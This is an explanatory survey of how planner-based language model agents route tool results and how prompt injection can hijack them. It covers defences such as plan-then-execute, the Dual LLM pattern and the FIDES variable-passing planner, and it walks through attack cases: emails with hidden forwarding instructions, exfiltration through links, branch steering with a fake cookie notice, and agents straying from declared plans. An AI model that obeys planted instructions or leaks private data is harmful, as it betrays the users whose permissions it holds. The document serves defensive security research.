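# Planner agents built on language models: how they route information and where sensitive data can leak

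## How a language model agent uses tools, and what an attacker can reach

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. It cannot open a mailbox or move money on its own. A language model agent connects the model to tools, which are software functions for tasks such as searching email, reading web pages, querying a database or making a payment. A user can then describe a task in plain words and leave the steps to the agent. In a planner agent, a component called the planner chooses each action, which determines which tools run and what text the model receives. Such an agent often handles its user's private data and text from strangers in the same task, and research on its security is mostly about the effects of combining the two.

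*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the risk with an everyday request. An employee asks an agent to "summarise my recent emails on Project X and send the summary to my manager". The task needs one tool that reads email and another that sends it, neither of which looks dangerous alone.

### How a model calls a tool

The model never runs a tool itself. The developer's software includes a description of each available tool and its parameters in the text sent to the model. The model then produces either an ordinary answer or a request in an agreed format that names a tool and its arguments. Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, describes how code handles a search request by scanning the model's output for the agreed pattern, extracting the search terms, running the search and putting the results into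 the next prompt. Willison wrote a working version in a few dozen lines of Python. Later systems use stricter formats, typically JSON, a standard notation for structured data, but the software still decides whether to carry out each request. This matters because a check placed between the request and its execution does not depend on the model's judgement.

Most agents repeat this exchange in what Costa and colleagues call the agent loop, which two earlier systems, ReAct and Toolformer, made popular. The software keeps a conversation history, a list of messages, each with a role. The system message comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions. A user message states the task, assistant messages contain the model's output, and tool messages contain the tools' results. At each turn, the software sends the history to the model. If the output is a tool request, the software runs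 the tool, appends the result and sends the longer history back. The loop ends when the model produces an answer instead of a tool request.

For the Project X task, the model first requests a search of the mailbox. The software runs the search and appends the emails as a tool message. The model now receives the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the full text of the emails. It then requests that a message be sent, with the manager's address and a summary as arguments. The software sends the message and records the result, and the model finishes with a short reply to the employee. The model's context is all the text it receives at a given turn. When it writes the message to the manager, its context includes every email that the search returned, regardless of who wrote it.

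The developer's code lists messages separately, each with its role, but the software joins them into one long string before the model receives them, with special markers where each message begins and ends. These markers are a convention that each developer sets in training, and *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) documents how much they differ between model families. Developers also train models to give each role a different level of authority. According to *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026), system messages outrank user messages, and the model should treat tool output as information rather than as commands.

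### Instructions hidden in data

Prompt injection is an attack on that ranking. The attacker gets instructions into the model's input, and the model follows them instead of, or alongside, the ones it should follow. In the direct form, the attacker types the instructions in. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the indirect form, in which the attacker plants instructions in content the agent is likely to retrieve, without interacting with the agent. The paper showed the attack working against Bing's chat assistant and code-completion tools. The instructions can be hidden from human visitors on a web page, or placed in a code repository or an email that an assistant will process.

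The technique requires little effort from the attacker. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score CVs. A candidate may get the model to approve their CV by hiding an instruction in its text. In the Project X task, the attacker needs only to send the employee an email that the search will pick up. Costa and colleagues suppose that this email contains an instruction to forward another message from the mailbox to an outside address. The agent has a tool for sending email and permission to use it, so the mail system would not necessarily block the message.

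Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that a less privileged party tricks into misusing its authority. Willison applies the term to assistants, which act with their user's permissions while reading text from anyone. The damage therefore depends more on the assistant's tools than on how clever the hidden text is. David C advises designers to consider the worst that could happen if the attacker had those tools directly.

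The most important attack outcome here is data exfiltration, the unauthorised transfer of data out of a system. For this to happen, the agent must have access to private data and some way to send it out. The most obvious way is a message to an outsider, but the agent can also put data in the address of a web request, or in a link or image in its answer. Willison notes that if the agent can make web requests by itself, the whole theft can happen invisibly.

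*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) lists other goals an attacker may have: unauthorised changes to a system, distortion of the agent's reasoning or output, and denial of service by exhausting its resources. Distortion can succeed without any improper tool call. For example, an email could cause the agent to omit a missed deadline from the Project X summary but still send the summary to the right manager.

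### Why a model cannot reliably tell the two apart

Older software had a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types database commands into a web form and the database executes them. Programmers now prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the data separately so that the database engine never interprets the data as a command. David C argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts what comes next in a run of text that doesn't separate commands from data, and concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix of the kind SQL injection has.

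*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces models' difficulty in separating instructions from data to their first processing step. In that step, a model converts each token, a word or fragment of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The token "send" gets the same embedding in the employee's request as in a stranger's email, so the model has to infer from the surrounding text whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. Earlier tests by some of the same researchers found no model that separated the two reliably, and neither careful prompting nor extra training solved the problem.

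Their remedy is to rotate the embeddings of all data tokens by a fixed amount, so that instructions and data have different representations from the start. To measure the effect, they placed a stray instruction in either the instruction part or the data part of the input. A model scores well if it follows the instruction in the first case and ignores it in the second. The rotation raised scores by 12 to 44 percentage points across the models they trained. It also cut the average success rate of injected instructions from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark, but only from 45% to 36% on another. The rotation therefore helps, but much less than parameterised queries helped databases. The tests also covered only small models in single exchanges, without tools.

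Ye and colleagues studied how models represent the roles internally. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in the markers for each of five roles, then trained simple classifiers to recover the role from the model's internal activations. Since the passages were the same, the classifiers could learn only the effect of the markers. The researchers then ran the classifiers on a short conversation about gardening. On average, the classifiers gave passages of the model's own reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in the user's markers. The role the model assigned to the text therefore depended on how it sounded and hardly at all on its markers. In a separate set of 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least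 confusion of roles to 70% where they found the most. This second result is only a correlation, but it fits the first, and together they explain why a model can treat a command in a web page as if it came from the user, despite its label.

Training makes models harder to fool, but not equally. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* summarises a public contest that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST, worked on with other institutes and AI companies. More than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. Every model was hijacked at least once. The number of successful attacks differed sharply between models, and the more capable models were not consistently safer. It is therefore safer for designers to assume that the model will sometimes obey the wrong text, and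 to build the rest of the system to limit the resulting harm.

### What the designs assume about the attacker

A claim that an agent is secure means little without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do and which parts of the system are trusted. Costa and colleagues describe a threat model that most work on planner agents broadly shares. They trust the user, the model, the system message, the tool descriptions and the rest of the agent's configuration. Planner agent designs also rely on the tools' code to work as intended. Trusting the model means assuming that no attacker has built or altered it, but the model may still follow an instruction that an attacker has planted.

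Only the content that tools fetch is untrusted, and an attacker can tamper with some of it but not all. A web search returns public text that anyone may have written, while a search of a company database returns confidential data from a reliable source. The attacker cannot see the text that passes between the software and the model, but outsiders can see the effects of some tool calls. The recipient of an email sees the email, and the owner of a website sees the visit in the site's traffic figures. An agent can therefore leak information through a call meant only to read data.

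Each of these assumptions can fail in practice. An honest user may paste in text from an attacker's page. Greshake and colleagues describe this route, and Willison concedes that it would defeat the defence he proposes. Tool descriptions may come from an outside supplier. A guarantee that rests on the shared threat model does not cover these cases.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to trigger a consequential action, meaning one that harms the system or its surroundings. Many designs share this aim. Applied literally to the Project X task, the rule would stop an ordinary agent from sending the summary after reading the emails, even when every email is innocent. Much of the work on planners is an attempt to keep this protection while still letting the agent send the summary.

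Data can also leak without an attacker. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread requests and make unnecessary tool calls even when all the data is trustworthy. For example, a model summarizing the Project X emails might include a colleague's medical leave, which one email mentions in confidence, or send the summary to the wrong manager because two managers have similar names. A filter for malicious instructions would miss both errors because neither involves such an instruction. Catching them requires a rule about who may receive what data. This is one reason some designs label data as well as screening it for attacks.

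### How AgentDojo tests an agent

AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), built at ETH Zurich and the company Invariant Labs, is the usual benchmark for comparing most of the designs. It gives an agent working tools in four simulated environments, each with its own stored state, such as an inbox, a calendar or a bank account. A user task is a legitimate request, such as paying a bill described in a file. An injection task is an attacker's goal, such as transferring money to the attacker's account. The benchmark pairs every user task with every injection task in the same environment and places the attacker's text where an outsider could plausibly have written it.

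| Environment | User tasks | Injection tasks, first version | Injection tasks, version 1.2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 14 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 5 |
| Travel (flights, hotels, restaurants) | 20 | 7 | 7 |
| Banking (payments, statements) | 16 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 35 |

The first version of AgentDojo had 629 pairings. The later counts come from Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, a reimplementation of the benchmark, while Costa and colleagues count 36 injection tasks. The Workspace total grew after CAISI, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, added goals that involve stealing data in bulk. According to the institute's *AgentDojo-Inspect*, these additions have since been merged into the original benchmark. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) reports over 900 pairings, so scores from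 different versions are not strictly comparable.

After each run, a short program applies fixed checks to the state of the environment, such as whether the money moved or the email went out. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a second model as judge because text that hijacks the agent could also hijack the judge.

The attack success rate is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. The task completion rate is the share of user tasks that the agent finishes correctly, usually with no attack present. Neither means much alone, since an agent that does nothing has an attack success rate of zero but also completes no tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that weaker models tended to be harder to attack, probably because they often failed at the attacker's task even when they attempted it.

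How low an attack success rate is also depends on the attacker. In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, the strongest existing attack succeeded against one model 11% of the time, and new attacks developed for that model raised the rate to 81%. On five selected injection tasks, making 25 attempts at each instead of one raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. The rate also gives equal weight to a harmless email to a stranger and the theft of a user's files. Because the benchmark checks whether the attacker's goals were met, a leak caused by the model's own error affects the results only if it also makes the user's task fail.

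*StepGuard* (2026) still uses AgentDojo, alongside a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, which has longer tasks in settings such as shopping and GitHub. AgentDyn also includes helpful third-party instructions, so an agent cannot do well by ignoring every instruction it finds in tool output.

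## What a planner is, and when its plan is fixed

Costa and colleagues split the software behind the agent loop into two parts so that they can study each separately. The planner chooses the agent's next action, and the planning loop carries it out and returns the result to the planner. A designer can then replace the planner without changing the loop.

A planner in this sense is a function. Its inputs are its own current state, σ, and the latest message in the conversation, m. Its outputs are a new state and one action:

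P(σ, m) = (σ′, action)

The message can be the user's request, a tool's result, or something the model has just produced, which is either a tool request or an answer. The state is whatever the planner has to remember between messages, such as the conversation history. The action is always one of three:

- Query sends the model a conversation history and a list of tools.
- MakeCall runs a tool with particular arguments.
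- Finish ends the conversation with a response to the user.

Every tool call therefore passes through a single point, where the loop can check it before running it.

### The planning loop and the basic planner

The loop takes only a few lines. In simplified notation, it reads:

```
loop(state, datastore, message):
1   state, action = planner(state, message)
2   if action is Query(history, tools):
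        loop(state, datastore, model(history, tools))
3   if action is MakeCall(tool, arguments):
        datastore, result = tool(datastore, arguments)
        loop(state, datastore, result)
4   if action is Finish(response):
        return response
```

The first message is the user's request. Line 1 gives the latest message to the planner and receives an action. If the action is a query, line 2 sends the history to the model and starts the loop again with the model's output as the latest message. If the action is a tool call, line 3 runs the tool and starts again with the tool's result. The call can also change the datastore, which stands for everything the tools can read or change, such as a mailbox or a bank account. Line 4 stops the loop.

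Costa and colleagues then define a basic planner, which turns this loop into the ordinary agent of the previous section:

```
basic_planner(history, message):
1   add message to history
2   if message is a user request or a tool result:
        return history, Query(history, all tools)
3   if message is a tool request from the model:
        return history, MakeCall(that tool, those arguments)
4   if message is an answer from the model:
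        return history, Finish(that answer)
```

This planner's state is the history. Line 2 passes the full history to the model whenever new input arrives from outside, and lines 3 and 4 carry out whatever the model's output specifies. All judgement about the task comes from the model, not the code.

For the Project X task, the basic planner runs six times and returns three queries, two tool calls and a final response. The emails are in the history starting with the second query, so from line 2 onwards a stranger's email can influence what the agent does.

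### Two meanings of the word

By this definition, every agent that uses tools has a planner, even if nobody would describe the agent as planning. Much of the security literature uses the word more narrowly, to mean a language model that writes out the steps of a task before the agent reads any tool output. Other components then carry out those steps. An agent with this kind of planner is a plan-first agent. An interleaved agent chooses each step after reading the results of the earlier ones, as the basic planner does.

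*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the standard interleaved design, in which an agent alternates between thoughts, actions and observations. An observation is what a tool returns. A thought is text that the model writes for itself, and its only effect is to add to the context for the next step. Some thoughts are plans. The model may divide a goal into parts, note which are complete and change course when something goes wrong. A ReAct agent can therefore plan in the everyday sense, but its plan is only text in the same context as the tool results.

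Web agents still mostly work this way, according to *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026). *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) adds that the agent's future actions stay unspecified until it receives its observations, whether these come from screenshots, structured text or a programming interface.

The three actions above can also describe a plan-first agent. Its planner queries the model once, when the user's request arrives, and stores the resulting list of steps in its state. When a tool result comes in, the planner saves it and returns MakeCall for the next step on the list. The basic planner would instead return Query, with the result in the history. This is the only difference between the two designs, but it greatly affects security.

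### From saving tokens to stopping attacks

The plan-first design began as a way to save money. *ReWOO* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that an interleaved agent resends its instructions, examples and whole history to the model at every step, so the amount of text the model must process grows with roughly the square of the number of steps. ReWOO divides the work among three modules. A Planner writes all the steps at once, Workers run the tools, and a Solver reads the collected results and writes the answer.

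The Planner has to refer to results that don't exist yet, so it gives each one a placeholder such as #E1. One test question was whether the Speaker of the US House of Representatives in 2023 was older than the Speaker the year before. A plan can look up one name in a document and the other on the web, then pass both placeholders to a step that compares ages, without the Planner seeing either name. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several lookups, ReWOO was slightly more accurate than ReAct and used about 2,000 tokens per question, compared with ReAct's 9,800 or so.

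Other systems of the time also planned in advance. *HuggingGPT* (2023) used ChatGPT to split a request into tasks before choosing a specialised model to run each one. *An LLM Compiler for Parallel Function Calling* (2023) ran tool calls in parallel to save time and could replan, so the plan in such systems was not always final.

Security researchers later adopted the design because untrusted content can't influence a plan made before the agent reads it. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues include plan-then-execute among the patterns they recommend against prompt injection. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains how to build it with the common software frameworks LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen.

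*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes a strict recent system that fixes the plan early. The system calls its planner once per user request, and an interpreter then runs the plan and cannot add, remove or reorder steps. If a check rejects the plan, the system stops and reports a failure. It does not send the reason back to the planner, because repeated attempts could eventually produce an unsafe plan that passes the check. Fixing the plan early also matters for proofs. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) excludes agents whose model chooses every call, because they have no plan against which to compare their behaviour.

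### What a fixed plan protects

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate the benefit with a user who asks an assistant to "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The assistant plans two calls, the first to read today's calendar and the second to send an email to John Doe's address. The email's body stays blank until the calendar arrives.

Suppose an attacker has sent the user a meeting invitation with instructions hidden in its description. The plan is already fixed when the agent reads the calendar, so the hidden text cannot add a third call, such as a search of the user's files. It also cannot change the recipient, because the address came from the user's request. But it can change the body of the email. John Doe might receive a schedule with a meeting missing, or a message written entirely by the attacker.

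The protected property is control-flow integrity, a term from conventional software security. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) define an agent as having it if the planner alone fixes which calls can run, in what order and under what conditions. An agent has data-flow security, a separate property, if untrusted data cannot manipulate the arguments of those calls or the values that decide between branches. The schedule plan has control-flow integrity but lacks data-flow security.

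An attack on the data flow can do serious harm. Del Rosario and colleagues describe an agent that looks up a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. Whoever controls the web page can turn that email into a phishing message, even though the agent follows its plan exactly. The attacker may not need to write an instruction. Girrens and Wang point out that if the plan is to pay whatever account an invoice names, an invoice with the attacker's account number is enough.

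The patterns Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe differ in how much of this they allow. In the action-selector pattern, the model translates the user's request into one or more actions from a list the developer wrote, and never sees what those actions return. Their example is a customer service chatbot that can fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct them to the password settings. In plan-then-execute, the model writes the list of calls itself and can read tool output while it fills in the calls' arguments. In code-then-execute, it writes a short program, which can call tools and use other models to process untrusted text. For the schedule, the program reads the calendar, has a separate model format the entries, and emails the result.

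| Pattern | What exists before the agent reads the calendar | What a hostile calendar entry can change |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | A choice from the developer's list of actions | Neither the choice of action nor any text that a model writes; the entry itself still appears if the action copies the calendar into an email |
| Plan-then-execute | A list of calls with some arguments left blank | The arguments left blank, here the body of the email |
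| Code-then-execute | A program that states where each argument comes from | The arguments that the program takes from the calendar, and the choice of branch if a condition depends on the calendar |

All three designs stop the calendar entry from adding a tool call. The action-selector gives the strongest protection, but it can handle this request only if the developer has already built a "send my schedule" action. Code-then-execute leaves the email's body as exposed as plan-then-execute does, but its program shows which data reaches which step. The model that formats the schedule receives only the calendar, so a hidden instruction cannot make it include a private detail from elsewhere in the conversation. A plan-then-execute agent that writes the email's body with its full context in view could be made to include one.

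### Tasks that a fixed list of calls cannot do

Some requests don't contain enough information for anyone to list the calls in advance. Costa and colleagues make this idea exact. In their model, a task consists of a user request, a list of tools and a set D of datastores in which the agent might find itself, for example all the mailboxes the user might have. For each datastore d, let S(d) be the set of action sequences that solve the task there, counting tool calls and the final response but leaving out queries to the model. The task is data-independent if at least one sequence works everywhere:

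⋂ S(d) ≠ ∅, taken over all d in D

If no sequence works everywhere, the task is data-dependent.

A request to read the three newest emails and forward them to a colleague on Slack is data-independent, because the agent reads three emails and then sends the result, whatever the emails contain. The second call must be able to refer to the result by a name, or variable, since the text of the message differs between mailboxes. The Project X task is also data-independent if a separate model without tools writes the summary.

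Suppose a user asks the planner to read the three newest emails and create a calendar event if one of them proposes a meeting. A correct sequence of calls must create an event if an email proposes, for example, a meeting with Alice and Charlie on Friday at 3pm, and must not create one otherwise. No sequence is correct in both cases, so the task is data-dependent. Adding calls to the list doesn't help, because the call that creates the event is a mistake when nobody has proposed a meeting.

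The basic planner can do both tasks if its model is good enough, because the model receives each result before making the next choice. An attacker also relies on the model receiving these results.

Tasks of the second kind make up a small part of the usual benchmark, AgentDojo. Costa and colleagues classify 5% of its Workspace tasks, 10% of its Travel tasks, 44% of its Banking tasks and 43% of its Slack tasks as data-dependent, or 20 of 97 overall. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2026) counts only six, but its criterion is that the agent must change its plan or its security policy partway. That is probably stricter, since a branch prepared in advance can handle some data-dependent tasks. On either count, an agent with a fixed plan can score well on AgentDojo and still be unable to do much of what people want from an assistant. All 60 user tasks in *AgentDyn*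 (2026) require planning along the way, and agents whose defences rely on an initial plan complete far fewer of them.

Requests also differ in how much they leave open. In an example from *Trident* (2026), a manager named Jane forwards a caterer's email about a team event, containing an invoice and a few requests, and the user asks the agent to deal with them and pay from the team account. The user has specified whose email it is, what it concerns and which account to use, but the agent has to read the email to learn what needs doing. *Trident* calls this partial dependence. An agent that fixes its plan before reading the email is safe from instructions hidden in it but cannot finish the job. Under full dependence, as in "Do what Jane's email says", the user specifies only where to look, and no policy can always separate what the user wanted from what an attacker wrote.

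*AutoDojo* (2026) draws a similar distinction between requests that leave the action open and requests that leave only its details open. For example, "Pay the bill in bill-december-2023.txt" specifies the action but leaves the payee and the amount to the file. A fixed plan can read the file, extract the two values and make the payment, but anyone who can edit the file can still choose the payee. The formal definition therefore identifies the tasks that a fixed plan can complete, including some that are dangerous.

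### Cases between the two designs

Many real agents fit neither description neatly. A useful test is whether tool output can change which actions occur.

An agent may need to change its plan after an error. Xiang and colleagues describe an agent that has to fetch last week's sales from a billing service. Its plan uses an address that the service has since retired, so the call fails with an error message explaining the change. An agent with a strictly fixed plan can only repeat the call or give up, while one that can replan could read the updated documentation and switch to the new address. Xu and colleagues found that ReWOO, which fixes its plan in advance, withstood tool failures better than ReAct. When they made every tool return "No evidence found", ReAct's accuracy on HotpotQA fell from 41% to zero, while ReWOO's fell from 42% to 13%. This result may not apply to the billing example,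 because HotpotQA asks general-knowledge questions, which a model can sometimes answer without evidence, whereas it would have to retrieve last week's sales.

If the planner reads the error message to replan, tool output can change later actions, and the agent is interleaved from then on. Mallick, Rose and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Kaer* about systems that rewrite their security policy at each step in response to what has happened so far. Such a system is again a ReAct agent, and an attacker can influence its policy.

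Their own system, Kaer, restricts what the planner receives from the agents it coordinates, any of which may be malicious. An agent that fails at its subtask selects a reason from a fixed list, and the planner receives that reason but nothing else the agent has written. The planner can then change only the unfinished part of the plan, using a fixed set of repairs, and software checks the new plan against the policy. In tests with two models, Kaer blocked 92% and 88% of attacks, while an undefended system, Magentic-One, blocked 35% and 48%. Most of the attacks that succeeded against Kaer used agents' ordinary outputs, which it passes along without verifying.

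A malicious agent can still report a false failure and trigger a repair, so the answer to the test is still yes, but to a limited degree. *Trident* measures that degree in bits. A yes-or-no answer drawn from untrusted data uses one bit of one budget, and signals that an attacker can cause, such as a failed query, count against a second budget. If the two budgets add up to n bits, the attacker can choose among at most 2ⁿ observable sequences of actions, if everything else stays the same. A total of three bits allows at most eight sequences, and a total of zero means the attacker cannot change the sequence.

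An agent that writes a to-do list before starting is not necessarily a plan-first agent, because it may not follow the list. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested how often agents follow a plan when nothing enforces it. They had a model write a plan and gave it to an ordinary ReAct agent as part of its context. Across three models and four benchmarks, the share of runs that completed the planned steps in order ranged from 12% to 68%. The share was lowest for long plans. With one model on a set of web tasks, it fell from 73% for the shortest plans to 6% for plans of more than ten steps.

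The agents in these tests strayed from their plans even though no attacker was involved. Even the successful runs are weak evidence of security, because the check allowed extra actions between the planned ones. An agent that completed its plan but also forwarded a private email along the way would have passed. A plan restricts an agent only if software outside the model enforces it. Without that enforcement, tool output can change the agent's actions as freely as if it had no plan.

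A system can also enforce the overall plan without fixing the calls within each step. In a hybrid design that Del Rosario and colleagues describe, the overall plan is fixed but a ReAct agent carries out each step, so tool output can influence any call the agent makes with that step's tools. They advise giving each step only the tools it needs, so that an agent using a calculator to work out a total cannot send an email.

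The hardest case is a fixed plan with branches, which Foerster and colleagues built for agents that operate a computer through its screen. Their planner writes the entire plan, including alternatives for situations the agent may meet, before seeing the screen. At each branch point, a separate model checks the screen for a condition, such as whether a cookie notice is visible, and the interpreter takes the corresponding branch. These plans averaged 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about five calls and four branches for AgentDojo tasks.

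This agent has control-flow integrity by their definition, because the planner wrote every branch and every condition. An attacker can still influence which branch runs, which the researchers call branch steering. They demonstrated it with an advertisement made to look like a cookie notice. The plan included a step for dismissing such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. Tool output changed which actions the agent took, but only among those the planner had written. The protection this gives the user depends on the most harmful path in the plan.

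Branches also cannot cover every case. Xiang and colleagues give the example of an agent that fixes failing software tests. Each repair changes what fails next, so nobody can list the possibilities beforehand. Xu and colleagues had already found this limit in a simulated household, where the task was to put a vase in a safe. A planner that doesn't know where the vase is has to write a plan that searches every drawer, shelf and cabinet in the room.

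An agent can choose its actions one at a time and still keep tool output from affecting them, because what the planner has read when it chooses an action matters more than when it chooses. Girrens and Wang object that interleaved defences call the planner again after it has observed tool outputs, which exposes its later decisions to untrusted content. Whether this happens depends on what the planner sees. Costa and colleagues describe a planner that receives only a variable name in place of each result. If it cannot look inside the variables, it can complete only data-independent tasks, just as if it had listed all its calls at the start.

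## How results pass from one step to the next

A planner can use a tool's result without reading it if ordinary software stores the result and sends it to the next step. The less of a result the planner reads, the less hostile text in it can change. Published designs move results in four ways.

| How the result travels | Who reads it | What hostile text in it can still affect |
|---|---|---|
| In full, added to the planner's context | The planner | Every later choice of tool and argument, and the answer |
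| In a variable | No model; software copies it into a later call or the answer | Whatever receives the copy, such as the body of a message |
| Through a quarantined model, whose output goes into a new variable | The quarantined model | That output, and every call or answer that includes it |
| As a short answer of fixed form, such as yes or no | The quarantined model reads the content, and the planner reads the answer | Which of the permitted answers the planner receives, and so which step it takes next |

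A quarantined model is a language model that has no tools and reads untrusted content for the planner. The basic planner adds every result to its context in full. More secure designs combine the other three routes, and many of them build on a blog post from April 2023.

### The Dual LLM proposal

In that post, Willison divided an assistant between two instances of a language model and ordinary software called the controller. The Privileged LLM is the planner, which receives the user's request and can request tool calls. The Quarantined LLM processes untrusted content, and Willison assumes that this model may "go rogue at any moment". The same underlying model can fill both roles, as GPT-4o did when Costa and colleagues tested a later version. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the idea as keeping separate conversations, so that untrusted text in one cannot affect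 actions chosen in the other.

Willison's example is a user who wants a summary of their latest email:

1. The user makes the request, and the controller passes it to the planner.
2. The planner asks for the latest email and assigns it to a variable, `$VAR1`.
3. The controller fetches the email and stores its text under that name. It does not show the text to the planner.
4. The planner asks for the quarantined model to summarise `$VAR1`.
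5. The controller replaces the name with the email's text and sends the resulting prompt to the quarantined model.
6. The quarantined model returns a summary.
7. The controller stores the summary as `$VAR2` and tells the planner only that the step is complete.
8. The planner writes a reply to the user with `$VAR2` where the summary should go.
9. The controller inserts the summary and displays the reply.

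The planner has read only the user's request and two variable names. If the email contains an instruction to empty the mailbox, the only model that reads the instruction has no tool for deleting anything. The controller copies the dangerous text at several points but never interprets it.

Willison allows the planner to see the quarantined model's output in one case. If the model sorts text into a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that the output is one of them and then pass it to the planner. Any other output has to stay in a variable, because it may repeat an attack from the text the model processed.

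Some systems are called "dual-LLM" but do not follow this rule. *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for testing multi-agent systems, includes a "dual-LLM" defence in which the quarantined model summarises each tool result and the planner reads the summary. The quarantined model has instructions to leave out anything that looks like a prompt, but hostile text may override them. Tests of this defence therefore do not measure how well Willison's proposal works.

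Willison himself called the proposal "pretty bad". He expected it to make assistants more complicated to build and less pleasant to use. The complexity worried him more, because a single programming mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo all the other work. He also pointed out that a hostile email could still exploit the user by making the summary on the user's screen include an encoded copy of private data and a request to paste that copy into a website. Willison generally distrusts using AI to detect attacks, but he thought a model that warned users about such requests might be worthwhile, because a false alarm would do little harm.

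### A planner that works with names

Costa and colleagues turn the idea into an exact algorithm, the variable-passing planner. Its state contains the conversation history and a memory, which maps variable names to stored results. In simplified notation:

```
variable_planner(history, memory, message):
1   if message is a user request:
        add message to history
        return (history, memory), Query(history, all tools)
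2   if message is a tool result:
        create a new name x
        memory[x] = the result
        add x to history
        return (history, memory), Query(history, all tools)
3   if message is a tool request from the model:
        add message to history
        replace each variable name in the arguments with its value
        return (history, memory), MakeCall(that tool, those arguments)
4   if message is an answer from the model:
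        add message to history
        return (history, memory), Finish(that answer)
```

Line 2 puts a new variable name in the history where the basic planner would put the result. Line 3 replaces the name with its value, but only after the model has chosen the call. The history keeps the call as the model wrote it, with the name instead of the value, so the value stays out of the planner's context even after a tool has used it. Any hostile text in the result also stays in memory, which matters if variables persist after the request ends.

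The model has to use variable names correctly. Constrained decoding can enforce part of this by blocking output that breaks a required format, such as a reference to a variable that doesn't exist. Descriptive names like `#read_emails_0.subject` also help. In tests, GPT-4o still sometimes confused one variable with another.

A planner can sometimes learn something about a result even when the text is hidden. FIDES, the full planner that Costa and colleagues built, creates variables only for the parts of a result that are less trusted than the planner's current context, and leaves the rest visible. The tested version of the variable-passing planner did the same. In one test, the user asked for Alice to be added to the Slack channel with the fewest messages. The channel names and messages were all in variables, but each message had its own variable, so the planner could count the messages. It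 added Alice to a channel with an empty message list. Anyone able to post in that channel could have changed the planner's choice, even though the planner didn't read the posts.

Planners also guess at data they cannot read. One planner, asked about a New Year's gift, found a single transaction dated 1 January and reported its amount without seeing the description. Another was instructed to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. It could read the amounts and dates, classified a large payment as suspicious, and changed the password without looking at the description. No untrusted text influenced this decision, but the planner made it on partial evidence.

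Costa and colleagues add a tool called `inspect`, which the planner can call when it needs a variable's content. The tool copies the variable's value into the history, and from then on the planner is as exposed to hostile text in that value as the basic planner would be. The planner needs this tool for a request to complete today's tasks from a to-do app, because the list determines which other tools to call.

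In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) require the planner to explain why it needs a variable's content, and to list the calls it expects to make afterwards, before it opens the variable. The planner can also ask the user for endorsement, a deliberate decision to treat this untrusted data as trusted. For an email containing ten tasks, one endorsement can replace ten separate approvals, but it covers the whole email, including any instruction the user failed to notice.

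Costa and colleagues compared three planners on AgentDojo with all checks on tool calls switched off. They counted 152 successful injections against the basic planner, none against the variable-passing planner, and 21 against FIDES, which could also inspect variables and query a quarantined model. Those 21 succeeded because nothing stopped FIDES from opening a hostile variable and continuing with its run. Variables protect a planner only if it doesn't open them or if something limits what it can do after opening them.

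In May 2026, Microsoft announced in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* that FIDES was part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. According to Microsoft's documentation, hiding untrusted content behind variables is optional in the framework.

### Three email tasks

Costa and colleagues compare the designs on three requests about the three newest emails in a mailbox: forward them to someone on Slack, summarise them and send the summary, or create a calendar event if one of them contains a meeting request. In the table, `query_llm` is the call to the quarantined model, and names that start with # are variables.

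| Task | Design | Calls, in order | Untrusted content the planner reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | Basic | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `send_message(user, emails)` | The emails, after call 1 |
| Forward | Variables | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `send_message(user, #read_emails_0)` | None |
| Summarise | Basic | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `send_message(user, summary)` | The emails, after call 1 |
| Summarise | Variables with inspection | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `inspect(#read_emails_0)` 3. `send_message(user, summary)` | The emails, after call 2 |
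| Summarise | Variables with a quarantined model | 1. `read_emails(3)` 2. `query_llm("Summarize", #read_emails_0)` 3. `send_message(user, #query_llm_0)` | None |
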